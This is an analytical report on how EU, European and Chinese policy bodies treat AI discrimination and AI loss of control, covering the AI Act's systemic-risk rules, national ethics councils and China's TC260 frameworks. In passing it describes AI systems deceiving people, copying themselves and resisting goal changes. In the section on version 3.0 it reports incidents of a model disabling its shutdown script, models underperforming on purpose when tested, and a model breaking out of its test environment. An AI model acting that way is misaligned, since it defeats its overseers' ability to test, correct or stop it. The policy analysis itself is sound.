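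The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build products on it and their customers. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

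Capability is hard to measure in advance, so the Act contains a presumption. A model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The threshold is a stand-in for capability, and its drafters chose it for clarity rather than scientific precision, as the glossary entry *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)* notes. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

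training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and falls below it. A company that finds a more efficient way to train could build a dangerous model that also falls below the threshold. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, and a company whose model is above it can try to show that the model presents no systemic risk.

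### The 2025 Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how a company should assess systemic risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides the details. Independent experts led the drafting, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, chaired one of the working groups. Companies may sign the code or show another way that they comply with the law.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the code's chapter on safety and security into a document that a company could adopt. METR is an American organisation that tests advanced models. In its version, as in the code, a company always has to assess four systemic risks:

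- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** a model makes it much easier to design, acquire or use such weapons, or makes their effects much worse.
- **Cyber offence:** a model does the same for sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.
- **Loss of control:** a model escapes human direction, for example by deceiving people, copying itself or resisting changes to its goals.
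- **Harmful manipulation:** a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who take important decisions.

The company considers fundamental rights at an earlier and looser stage, when it reviews possible risks to these rights, public health, safety, public security and society. The August 2025 version by METR gives freedom of expression, economic security and the concentration of power as examples. The company then selects which of these risks to assess fully, based partly on whether a risk stems from the model's advanced capabilities and whether the harm could be large and widespread. So every company has to test whether its model helps people make nerve gas, but each decides for itself whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk.

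### A hiring system and a frontier model

Suppose a software company in Lyon sells a supermarket chain a program that ranks job applicants. Hiring is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Before selling the program, the company has to set up a process for managing risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the program so that a person can supervise and overrule it. It must then declare that the program complies and register it in an EU database. The supermarket has to assign competent staff to supervise the rankings, keep the program's logs, and tell applicants that it is using such a system. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation of the program's role in the decision. If the buyer were a town council instead of a private supermarket, it would also have to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

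None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the date for employment uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If the company sells its program before then and never significantly changes the design, the duties will not apply to it unless a public authority uses it, in which case the final deadline is August 2030. Until the duties apply, an applicant has to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws. Since July 2026, however, both the company and the supermarket may, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias.

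An American company training a frontier model that it expects to pass 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. If it follows METR's version of the code, it starts assessing systemic risks when training begins and runs lighter tests along the way, for instance each time the effective computation doubles. For each risk, it defines capability tiers, including at least one beyond what its models can do, and decides in advance which safeguards each tier requires. METR's sample tier for cyber offence is a model that succeeds half the time at attacks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before release, the company completes a full assessment, normally gives outside evaluators access, and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It repeats the assessment at least every six months for its most capable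 models, with some exceptions. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

Suppose testers notice that the model scores the same CV lower when the applicant has a Turkish name. The American company has to consider whether this is a systemic risk. It could argue that far weaker models have the same fault, so the fault is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and leave it out of the full assessment. From December 2027, the company in Lyon, which builds its ranking program on the model, will have to look for the bias itself. Every other company that builds hiring software on the model will have to do the same separately, although the developer was in the best position to find the fault.

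If the American company also made the hiring program, the AI Office would normally supervise both. The Omnibus gave the office that power over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed the system and the model.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Early drafts of the code listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every company had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for companies to consider. The Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation based in Washington, objected that the draft failed to protect fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders, based in Paris, left the drafting process because it saw no real protection for people's access to reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to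 the Commission to object that a voluntary code was narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed on.

Each side can find support in the Act. Its definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and a recital lists harmful bias and discrimination among the harms models may cause, alongside weapons and models that copy themselves. But the definition also limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities. A strict reading would exclude discrimination, which existed before large models. It would also exclude much manipulation, which does not require a frontier model either, yet manipulation is one of the four compulsory risks. The drafters seem to have applied the limit more strictly to discrimination than to manipulation.

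The best-known safety organisations had other complaints about the final code, instead of defending the shorter list as the American quarrel would suggest. The Future Society, an AI governance organisation that began at Harvard and works in Brussels, said the code had been weakened because regulators would receive important information too late and whistleblowers would have too little protection. In 2024, Risto Uuk, who led the Future of Life Institute's research on EU policy, had published a taxonomy with several colleagues that listed thirteen categories of systemic risk, including both structural discrimination and loss of control. European safety groups often have American or British funders, but they do not seem to have imported the American argument in this case.

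The code certainly treated the two camps' topics differently, and that difference probably has Anglophone roots. The compulsory risks closely resemble those in the safety frameworks that American companies had already written, few of which, as Silva and Oduro found, had any trigger for discrimination. There is less evidence that the two groups of people worked separately. Rights organisations and safety researchers took part in the same drafting process, though nobody has published a count of who worked with whom. As for rivalry, the rights organisations directed their complaints at the Commission, the drafters and the companies. The drafters could have put discrimination back on the compulsory list without removing loss of control.

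The official reasons for the 2026 delay were late standards and unprepared national authorities, and industry had been pressing for lighter rules for some time. These reasons had little to do with fear of extinction. At first sight, the delay still fits the ethics camp's distraction complaint better, because the EU is already enforcing rules on catastrophic misuse and loss of control while applicants for jobs and loans wait until December 2027 for the protection the Act promised them. But the same amendment also banned AI-made intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which are present harms, and those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, a year before the rules on hiring.

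## Ethics councils and technology assessment offices in continental Europe

The expert group behind the EU's 2019 guidelines was temporary, but several European countries have standing bodies that advise on new technology. A national ethics council advises on moral questions, such as whether software should help decide which children social workers take into care. A technology assessment office advises a parliament on how a technology is likely to affect the economy, the environment and daily life. Neither the ethics camp nor the safety camp set these bodies up, so they are a good place to look for people who treat discrimination and loss of control over AI as parts of one subject.

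### Members, money and topics

Public budgets pay for all the bodies in the table, and politicians appoint or hire most of them.

| Body | Who appoints or hires | Who does the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Council | President of the Bundestag, the German parliament | 26 experts, including philosophers, lawyers, doctors and theologians | Federal budget |
| CNPEN, a French pilot committee on digital ethics | France's bioethics council, at the prime minister's request | Experts in computing, philosophy and law, among others | French state |
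| TAB, the Bundestag's technology assessment office | The Bundestag, by contract | Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and two partner institutes | The Bundestag |
| Rathenau Instituut, Netherlands | Education minister, who appoints the board | The institute's own researchers | Education ministry |
| STOA, the European Parliament's technology panel | The parliament's committees | Members of the parliament, with staff and hired researchers | European Parliament |
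| Norwegian Board of Technology | Norwegian government | Board members and a secretariat | Norwegian state |

Politicians often suggest the topics these bodies study. The president of the Bundestag asked the German Ethics Council in October 2020 for a report on people and machines, although the council may also choose its own subjects. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, referred generative AI to CNPEN, and the Dutch interior ministry asked the Rathenau Instituut to study it. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Bundestag commissioned a similar study from TAB in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared.

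The same people sometimes advise on ethics and assess technology. The Bundestag first hired a department of the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe to run its technology assessment office (TAB) in 1990, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung*, and put the office outside its own administration to keep it close to existing research. TAB's *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft* (2025) lists Armin Grunwald, who joined the German Ethics Council in 2021, as the office's head.

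Technology assessment offices also exist outside continental Europe. Britain's parliament has one, and *Documents*, a page kept by EPTA, the European network of these offices, lists an American project alongside German and Dutch ones. Both countries still had the 2023 quarrel between the AI ethics and AI safety camps, despite having such offices.

### Uniting two concerns or omitting one

A body unites the two sets of concerns if it examines both and works out how one affects the other. If it examines discrimination but never loss of control, its members won't disagree about which to prioritize, but only because they haven't considered both. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether removing all the material on one concern would require changes to the rest.

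The German Ethics Council published *Mensch und Maschine* (*Humans and Machines*) on 20 March 2023, two days before the pause letter. Its stated central question is whether AI expands or diminishes human authorship, roughly people's ability to act for their own reasons and answer for what they do. For example, software that scores the risk to a child may draw a social worker's attention to something she missed, which expands what she can do. But if she would have to justify every departure from the score, she may simply follow it, which diminishes her authorship.

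Nearly half of the roughly 300 pages of main text cover medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. Bias and discrimination have four pages under their own heading, privacy and surveillance also have four, and predictive policing has seven. No heading mentions work, catastrophe or a machine beyond human control. The closest the text comes to catastrophic misuse is a three-page discussion of path dependence, secondary uses and misuse.

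The German Ethics Council came closer to addressing loss of control than its headings suggest. It devoted four pages to AI's effects on human skills and three to dependence on critical infrastructure, and its *Press release 02/2023* (2023) mentions recommendations against both dependence and the loss of important abilities. If welfare office staff forget how to judge a case without software, they can no longer correct the software, and so lose control slowly without any machine deceiving or resisting them.

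The safety camp also worries about systems that resist being stopped. The council spent 22 pages on what intelligence, reason, action and responsibility are, but a system that copies itself to another server is hard to stop whether or not it "acts" in the philosophical sense. The German report therefore seems to have left out catastrophic misuse and uncooperative machines. This was hardly a snub to the safety camp, since the request for the report dated from 2020 and the council held its public hearing with AI researchers in February 2021.

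CNPEN adopted its opinion on 30 June 2023, a month after the statement on extinction. *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023) begins its discussion of ethical issues with the models' relation to truth, manipulation for which nobody is responsible, the need to keep human and machine output distinguishable, and people's habit of attributing human qualities to chatbots. It then turns to emergent behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in large models although nobody designed them. Safety researchers care about this too, because a developer who cannot predict a model's abilities cannot be sure of controlling it. Still, most of these headings concern what chatbots do to their users' beliefs, and the section on emergence does not amount to an assessment of catastrophic risk.

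### The Dutch, German and European assessment offices

The Rathenau Instituut's *Generative AI* (2024), which draws on literature, workshops and interviews, begins with the dispute between the camps. It notes that some experts think AI threatens humanity's survival, while others call this exaggerated or point to short-term risks such as prejudice.

The Rathenau Instituut's *Risks of generative AI necessitate restraint in use* draws conclusions mostly about the short term. It says that generative AI amplifies discrimination and insecurity and adds risks to intellectual property and human development. The researchers also asked whose jobs would change and who would protect creative workers, so work is more prominent here than in the German council's headings. They warned that a few technology companies could weaken democratic control and that the AI Act might not be enough. None of these conclusions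 depends on the sentence about human survival, so the institute mentioned both concerns without connecting them.

The Rathenau Instituut's later work has not focused more on catastrophic risks. *AI and Science* describes a project, running from June 2025 to October 2026, on how AI changes scientific knowledge, quality control and the skills that scientists need. The institute's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) describes its job partly as giving society a voice, which probably leads it to give more attention to harms that people can already report.

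TAB's agenda is broader. Its activity report for 2024 and 2025 (TAB, 2026) covers topics from biotechnology and energy to resilience in crises, and the office also scans for early signs of technological change. EPTA lists a new TAB project on the potential and risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Such a project could easily bring ethics and safety concerns together, since an agent that handles benefit claims could treat some claimants unfairly and also fail to stop when instructed. The project's title does not show whether TAB will examine both.

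Recent papers from the European Parliament's panel, STOA, address questions other than the division between AI ethics and AI safety. *What if generative AI is reaching its limits?* (2025) describes a disagreement between optimists, who expect larger models and better fine-tuning to fix the technology's faults, and pessimists, who think the method is nearing its limits. Models released in the year since have supported the optimists' view. STOA also raised the strain on energy supplies and questioned the trillions committed to a race for artificial general intelligence, partly because other approaches might give the EU a competitive advantage. This dispute is about capability and investment, and people from either the ethics or the safety camp could take either side. *EU civic engagement* (2026), which is about using digital tools and AI to involve citizens in making EU policy, is even less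 related to the division.

### Norway's report on superintelligence and human rights

The clearest case of unity between AI ethics and AI safety comes from Norway, which is outside the EU. In December 2025 the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) and the national human rights institution (NIM) published a joint report on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Teknologirådet and NIM (2025) imagined four versions of 2030, in which companies, states, a global body or nobody controls the technology, and considered how each would affect privacy, free speech, democracy, welfare and protection from discrimination.

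| Topic | German Ethics Council, 2023 (about 300 pages) | Teknologirådet and NIM, 2025 (47 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Four pages | About two pages, shared with dignity and privacy, and a recurring theme in the scenarios |
| Surveillance | Four pages, plus seven on predictive policing | Much of the five-page scenario on state control |
| Work | No heading | No heading |
| Catastrophic misuse | No heading; three pages include misuse in general | Part of a three-page scenario |
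| Loss of control | No heading; related pages on skills and dependence | About two pages, plus much of the same three-page scenario |

Teknologirådet and NIM's argument for equality depends on the state being able to enforce rights. Human rights law assumes that a state can both respect people's rights and make others respect them. A superintelligence that neither the state nor its citizens can direct would fall outside this arrangement. In the scenario without control, an openly available model produces an antibiotic that saves millions of lives, and people on hidden internet forums use the same model to create resistant bacteria. The authorities can no longer protect anyone, so a right not to suffer discrimination is of little use. This part of the argument therefore relies on the possibility of losing control.

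Conversely, a measure that safety researchers might welcome can create a danger that ethics researchers would recognise. If Norway spent part of its oil fund on a national superintelligence, the state could be held responsible for the system, which would help with control, and health care and welfare would improve. But officials would also gain the means to watch everyone and to intervene before a crime takes place. Even in the report's most hopeful scenario, the great powers agree to roll back some of their models only after American and Chinese systems have begun communicating on their own.

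The report gives less attention to discrimination by software that already makes decisions about loans and jobs than to what a superintelligence could infer, such as a person's sexual orientation from their shopping or their mental health from their typing. Its discussion of work is mainly about job applicants who cannot get AI help with their CVs. Because every scenario assumes superintelligence by 2030, the report is little help to a minister who thinks that date unlikely and wants to know how to divide a budget.

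Teknologirådet and NIM considered the complaint that superintelligence is a distraction. They wrote that talk of its imminent arrival attracts political attention and support for regulation, but also exaggerates how mature the technology is and draws attention away from more current problems. In their view, both companies seeking money and critics warning of disaster use hype. They still went on to study superintelligence, so they took the complaint as a reason to be careful rather than to choose a side.

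Much of the material comes from abroad. The reference list is largely in English and includes Bostrom, METR and the Future of Life Institute. The text also wrongly attributes the 2023 statement on extinction to the pause letter of the same year. It adopts arguments from both Anglophone camps but not their hostility to each other.

### Whether public money reduces rivalry

A permanent budget could plausibly make rivalry less likely, because an office that receives the same grant whether it studies hiring software or engineered viruses need not persuade a donor that the other subject is a waste of money. The Norwegian collaboration fits this idea, since the 2025 report was the two institutions' fourth joint report in four years. But neither institution belongs to the safety camp. Human rights lawyers and technology analysts combined the two topics, so the report does not show that ethics and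 safety researchers in Norway work together.

In *AI going rogue?*, a paper from Germany and Switzerland, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI with a grant from the German research ministry. All three have posts at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which runs the German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB), though the paper is not TAB's work. They found that many of the papers treated machines as rivals to people or calculated the odds of catastrophe, and almost none considered who owns the infrastructure or where the chips and energy would come from. They called such futures "wishful worries" and argued that any resources spent on one possible future are taken from another future or a present problem.

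This is the ethics camp's complaint about distraction, directed partly at Europeans. Bareis and colleagues criticised American organisations, but they also objected that the president of the European Commission had repeated the warning about extinction and that Bengio had helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice. They can conclude less about the safety camp from their evidence than they suggest, because they searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", which tend to find essays about doom rather than technical work on testing or supervising models. They also listed the investor Marc Andreessen among those who brought existential risk into American policy, although he is one of the best-known opponents of that worry.

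A project grant funded their work, so the paper leaves open whether permanent budgets reduce rivalry between the two camps. It does show that publicly funded researchers can take part in the dispute.

Mixed membership may hide disputes more than it prevents them. The mixed group behind the 2019 guidelines adopted them by consensus, but its members had fought over long-term risks, and Metzinger attacked the text in a newspaper the day it came out. Ethics councils also try to present a single position. A report that shows no disagreement may therefore come from members who agreed, members who argued and then compromised, or a council that never had a safety researcher.

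These bodies also have little power. They can't ban a product or fine a company, as the Commission can under the AI Act, and they don't test unreleased models as AI safety institutes do. They can be slow too. The German Ethics Council took almost two and a half years from the request to the report, and ChatGPT appeared in the meantime. Even a prompt, unified report would reach only one government, and Teknologirådet and NIM concluded that states probably could not regulate superintelligence alone.

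## 安全 and 伦理: what the Chinese words cover

Chinese officials discuss the dangers of AI mainly under two words, anquan (安全, "safety" or "security") and lunli (伦理, "ethics"). Their use of these words does not match the division between the AI safety and AI ethics camps. They list discrimination among anquan risks, and they have written human control over AI into rules on lunli.

Some of this overlap might exist because anquan covers both "safety" and "security". If so, the division between the two camps would be partly due to English vocabulary.

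### Definitions and sample phrases

Anquan means freedom from danger, whatever its source. English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and other unintended harm, and "security" for protection against attackers. Chinese writers use anquan for both and usually rely on a neighbouring word to make the meaning clear.

| Phrase | Usual translation | Sense of anquan |
|---|---|---|
| 人身安全 (renshen anquan) | personal safety | safety |
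| 安全、可靠 (anquan, kekao) | safe and reliable | safety |
| 网络安全 (wangluo anquan) | cybersecurity | security |
| 国家安全 (guojia anquan) | national security | security |
| 人工智能安全 (rengong zhineng anquan) | AI safety, AI security, or both | either or both |

*Anquan* is hardest to translate when it refers to AI. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report from a state research institute, compares AI *anquan* with traditional network *anquan* and data *anquan*, which makes "AI security" a natural translation. But TC260, a committee that writes technical standards under China's internet regulator, prefers "AI safety" in its English titles, even though its own name includes "cybersecurity".

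One sentence of principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) contains anquan five times. In a nearly identical passage in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the committee itself translated the word as "security" the first two times, "safety" the next two and "safe" the last. Channing Lee, an analyst at the Special Competitive Studies Project in the United States, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that the word's double meaning blurs the boundary between the risks of frontier models, the safety of the public and the security of the regime.

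Lunli combines the characters for human relations and principle, and ordinarily means the norms that should govern those relations. Officials mostly use it in the phrase keji lunli, the ethics of science and technology. A 2022 policy of the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, defines keji lunli as the values and norms of conduct that people should follow in research and technical development. This is closer to the research ethics of a hospital or university than to the work of the Anglophone ethics camp, because it starts from the duties of a technology's makers rather than the complaints of those it harms. The definition does not limit which harms count, so a developer can fail in those duties by building either a biased model or one that nobody can stop.

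### The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's most powerful internet regulator, guided the work. Contributors to version 2.0 included research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The Framework is non-binding guidance, though regulators can use it as a benchmark.

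In version 1.0, TC260 divided AI's anquan risks into two classes. Inherent risks, such as opaque models or stolen data, came from the technology itself. Application risks came from its use, and the committee sorted them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The real-world risks included both help with ordinary crime and help with building nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Threats to "ideological security" came under cyberspace, in the same item as discrimination, false information and leaks of private data.

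The Chinese heading for the ethical domain contains both words, since it reads roughly "anquan risks in the lunli domain". The official English shortens it to "Ethical risks". There are three items below it:

- AI could worsen discrimination and widen the gap between regions that have the technology and regions that do not.
- It could upset the traditional social order by changing industry and people's views on employment, having children and education.
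- It could one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

In 2024 a Chinese standards committee listed the safety camp's central fear, that AI could escape human control, as an ethical risk, two items below discrimination. Its remedies dealt more fully with discrimination. The committee recommended filtering training data and checking outputs for discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age and several other traits. For more serious dangers, it asked that AI in government, critical infrastructure and other key sectors have efficient emergency controls, which are a weak safeguard against AI that can copy itself.

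Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. It kept the overall structure and added principles for grading risks by severity, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, has the most detailed comparison of the two versions and identifies three large additions. For the first time, TC260 discussed the risks of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. It replaced the vague remark about views on employment with a plain warning that demand for traditional labour could fall significantly. It also wrote much more about catastrophe.

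Version 2.0 warned that extremists might obtain dangerous knowledge about weapons through systems that look up outside documents. To address loss of control, a new appendix on trustworthy AI listed human control first and called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. The committee suggested circuit breakers and a one-click control for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer cite Hong Yanqing, a Beijing law professor, who considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

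### Whether ethical risks were new in 2025

After the release of version 3.0 of the Framework, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explained its history on state television. In China Daily's English version, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he said that version 1.0 focused on inherent and application risks, and that version 2.0 added "derivative risks", including threats to jobs and ethical problems. A reader could easily conclude that ethics entered the Framework only in 2025.

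Version 1.0 already had an ethical domain, which included discrimination, employment and loss of control, so that conclusion is wrong. Wen's account is accurate about the class of derivative risks, which version 1.0 did not have. In the Chinese transcript in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen said that version 2.0 paid "further" attention to these risks, which supports this reading. In 2024 ethics was one of four areas in which people might use AI badly, and by 2025 it had moved to a separate class for AI's wider effects on society.

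### Where version 3.0 places each concern

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). This version defines the three classes by the source of the risk. Inherent risks are defects or weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people use AI wrongly, excessively or maliciously. Derivative risks are AI's effects on social structure, the natural environment, culture and ethical norms. They also include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

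Concerns from both Anglophone camps appear in all three classes.

| Class | A concern familiar to the ethics camp | A concern familiar to the safety camp |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Bias from the choice of features, weights or training data | Models that deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions |
| Application | Emotional dependence on care and companion robots | Agents that start cyberattacks nobody asked for |
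| Derivative | Damage to social structure and ethical norms | AI that escapes human control |

By the same definitions, job losses are derivative risks, where Wen put them in version 2.0, because they change the structure of society. Terrorists' use of weapons knowledge is malicious use and so an application risk, as it was in version 1.0. Every class therefore contains both "ethics" risks and "safety" risks.

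The 2026 text is also more concrete than earlier versions about AI escaping human control. In 2024 TC260 imagined that a self-aware machine might someday seize power. In 2026 the committee described reported incidents: a model that disabled the script meant to shut it down, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and a model that broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score. In the preface, the committee warned that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or control. It also promised timely action against threats to "human survival and development", whereas the corresponding passage of version 1.0 covered only national security, the public interest and individual rights.

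The Framework's long list covers both discrimination and control of AI but rarely connects them. Teknologirådet and NIM's report in Norway did connect them, showing how losing control of AI would undermine the state's ability to protect anyone from discrimination. In the Framework, a reader could delete nearly every item on discrimination without rewriting the items on control. One exception is a short item on training data, which warns that false or biased content can interfere with aligning a model to the right values. That item treats biased content, a cause of discrimination, as a cause of misalignment too, although the committee's stated worries are inaccurate and unlawful output.

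### Loss of control in Chinese ethics rules

Documents about lunli can also cover safety. In September 2021 an expert committee under China's science ministry published the Ethical (lunli) Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. Much of the document is typical of an ethics code, with requirements for fairness, privacy and accountability. But it also gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI whenever they like and to halt an AI system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control. TC260 used almost the same clause five years later in version 3.0, in a principle about preventing loss of control.

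The clause probably meant something different in 2021. A right to refuse a service or break off a conversation protects customers from companies, for example when someone wants to speak to a bank clerk but keeps reaching a machine. It resembles the human oversight in the EU's 2019 guidelines. In 2021, few people outside the safety camp expected that a commercial product might resist attempts to halt it. Chinese officials had already put a sentence about human control in their ethics rules, and it took on a more literal meaning as models improved.

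The Chinese government's April 2026 measures on ethics review of AI treat the two topics together. In an ethics review, a committee examines a project before or during the work. The measures' high-risk list includes both algorithms that can shape public opinion and highly autonomous systems. Both were already listed in the 2023 general rules on science ethics review, which require outside experts to check a listed project again after the institution's own committee has approved it. The 2023 entry on autonomous systems covers those that make decisions where there is a risk to health or to anquan, so the word anquan appears in a rule about lunli.

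Lunli (伦理), or "ethics", covers some risks that a British engineer would call safety problems. A Wuhan laboratory developing software to run a chemical plant without an operator, for example, would have to take the risk of an explosion to an ethics committee. The same committee might also review a news app whose recommendations can stir up a crowd. English-speaking researchers in the ethics camp study such apps too, usually because of their effect on democracy. In China, lunli also involves some political control, since regulators already require services that can mobilise the public to register their algorithms.

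Foreign and Chinese experts both treat ethics work as relevant to advanced AI. Lee mentions China's trial rules for science ethics review when she describes the country's small community concerned with frontier risk. An institute for technology ethics at Fudan University in Shanghai helped produce *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang 2026), a report on artificial superintelligence whose title few American safety organisations would choose.

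### Political content control

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and political language, thinks Western readers have too readily assumed that the word anquan refers to their own worries. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI anquan, which the English version calls "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of Carnegie read the pledge as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agreed on the need for safeguards against catastrophe. In response, Colville examined a standard for generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025, to which ten of the 17 companies had contributed.

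The standard lists 31 main anquan risks for developers to guard against. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity or endangering national security, come first. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. A set of sample questions, partly produced by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. In this setting, a "safe" model is one that gives politically acceptable answers. The list also includes discriminatory content, so a company can work against prejudice and censor its users under the same heading.

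Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes and offered similar praise. The test was small, but the answers are what one would expect from the standard. Zhipu regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings.

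Political security is also the first concern of the minister of state security, Chen Yixin. In a September 2026 essay, he named six categories of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces that use synthetic video and automated accounts to stir up unrest. An English translation has "AI Security" in its title, and "security" fits better here than "safety".

Carnegie's evidence still counts against any claim that anquan means only censorship. The committee wrote about circuit breakers and terrorists' access to knowledge of weapons, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about political content. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the American think tank New America, gives a more recent example in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (Sacks 2026), the Arabic edition of a Financial Times column. In September 2026 a report linked to the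 CAC covered dangers ranging from attacks on power and health systems to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and recommended evaluating systems before release. Sacks writes that at first glance the report could pass for an American or European memorandum.

The two sides of this argument mostly agree on the facts. Sheehan and Singer themselves describe control over political content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. Loss of control over AI appears mainly in non-binding guidance. In the EU, by contrast, binding duties on catastrophic risks took effect before those on biased hiring software. Both China and the EU use a broad official term to cover these risks, but the rules on each risk don't have equal legal force.

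The Party may not see content control and loss of control as separate subjects. Sheehan and Singer remark that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. Officials worried about a forged video of a leader and officials worried about a model that doesn't follow instructions can both be afraid of losing command. Lee asks whose control Xi Jinping means when he calls for AI to stay under human control. A safety researcher in California could endorse Xi's call but want something quite different from it.

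### How much the vocabulary explains

Chinese, like English, has separate words for safety and ethics, the subjects that divide the Anglophone camps. It does use one word, anquan, for both safety and security, but that can't explain why English speakers would split over safety and ethics while Chinese speakers treat them as one subject. The double meaning of anquan can help explain why TC260 lists accidents, hackers and hostile propaganda together, but not why the committee added prejudice and employment, or why a science ministry put the power to halt a machine into an ethics code.

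Evidence from other languages weakens the argument further. German speakers use Sicherheit for both safety and security, and Spanish speakers use seguridad. Like Chinese speakers, they add a word when they need the distinction, as in seguridad informática for computer security. If the ambiguity joined the two camps' concerns, it should have done so in Germany, but in 2023 the German Ethics Council gave discrimination its own heading and had none for a machine beyond human control. Officials in Brussels, who draft largely in English and so have both words available, brought the two sets of concerns together under "trustworthy AI". A single word is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for treating the concerns together, though three or four cases cannot rule out a small effect.

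The Framework's own history supports the same conclusion. Between 2024 and 2026, the words anquan and lunli stayed the same, but TC260 moved ethics from one class to another and went from describing loss of control as a prediction to describing it as a set of incidents. The models themselves and the committee's instructions are more likely causes of these changes than the words. One regulator asked a broad group of experts to list everything that could go wrong, and such a list will include both discrimination and loss of control in any language. The regulator also benefits from covering a wide range of risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy.

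Vocabulary probably matters more to foreigners who read these documents than to the people who write them. TC260's "AI Safety Governance Framework" could just as correctly be translated as "AI Security Governance Framework", which would make an American think of espionage and hacking. "Safety" suggests Bostrom and machines escaping human control, so an English reader may skim past the items on discrimination. The Chinese title doesn't suggest either focus, so a Chinese reader has to look at the contents.

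Chinese institutions also use the same words while pursuing different goals. Lee describes the main tension in Chinese policy as between control and speed. The CAC and the Ministry of State Security want to control information and data, while the planning and industry ministries want businesses and households to adopt AI quickly. She admits that the line between the two sides is blurry, since the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI-made content. Officials on both sides can invoke anquan because the official formula, which TC260 repeats in its principles, gives development and anquan equal weight.

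## Whether Chinese safety and ethics researchers form separate communities

Chinese officials address discrimination and loss of control over AI in the same documents, but the careers of China's leading AI experts are better evidence of whether safety and ethics researchers form separate communities. Some of these experts have helped write rules on lunli (ethics) and have also warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. It is much less clear whether less senior researchers move between the two subjects as easily.

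### Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Andrew Yao

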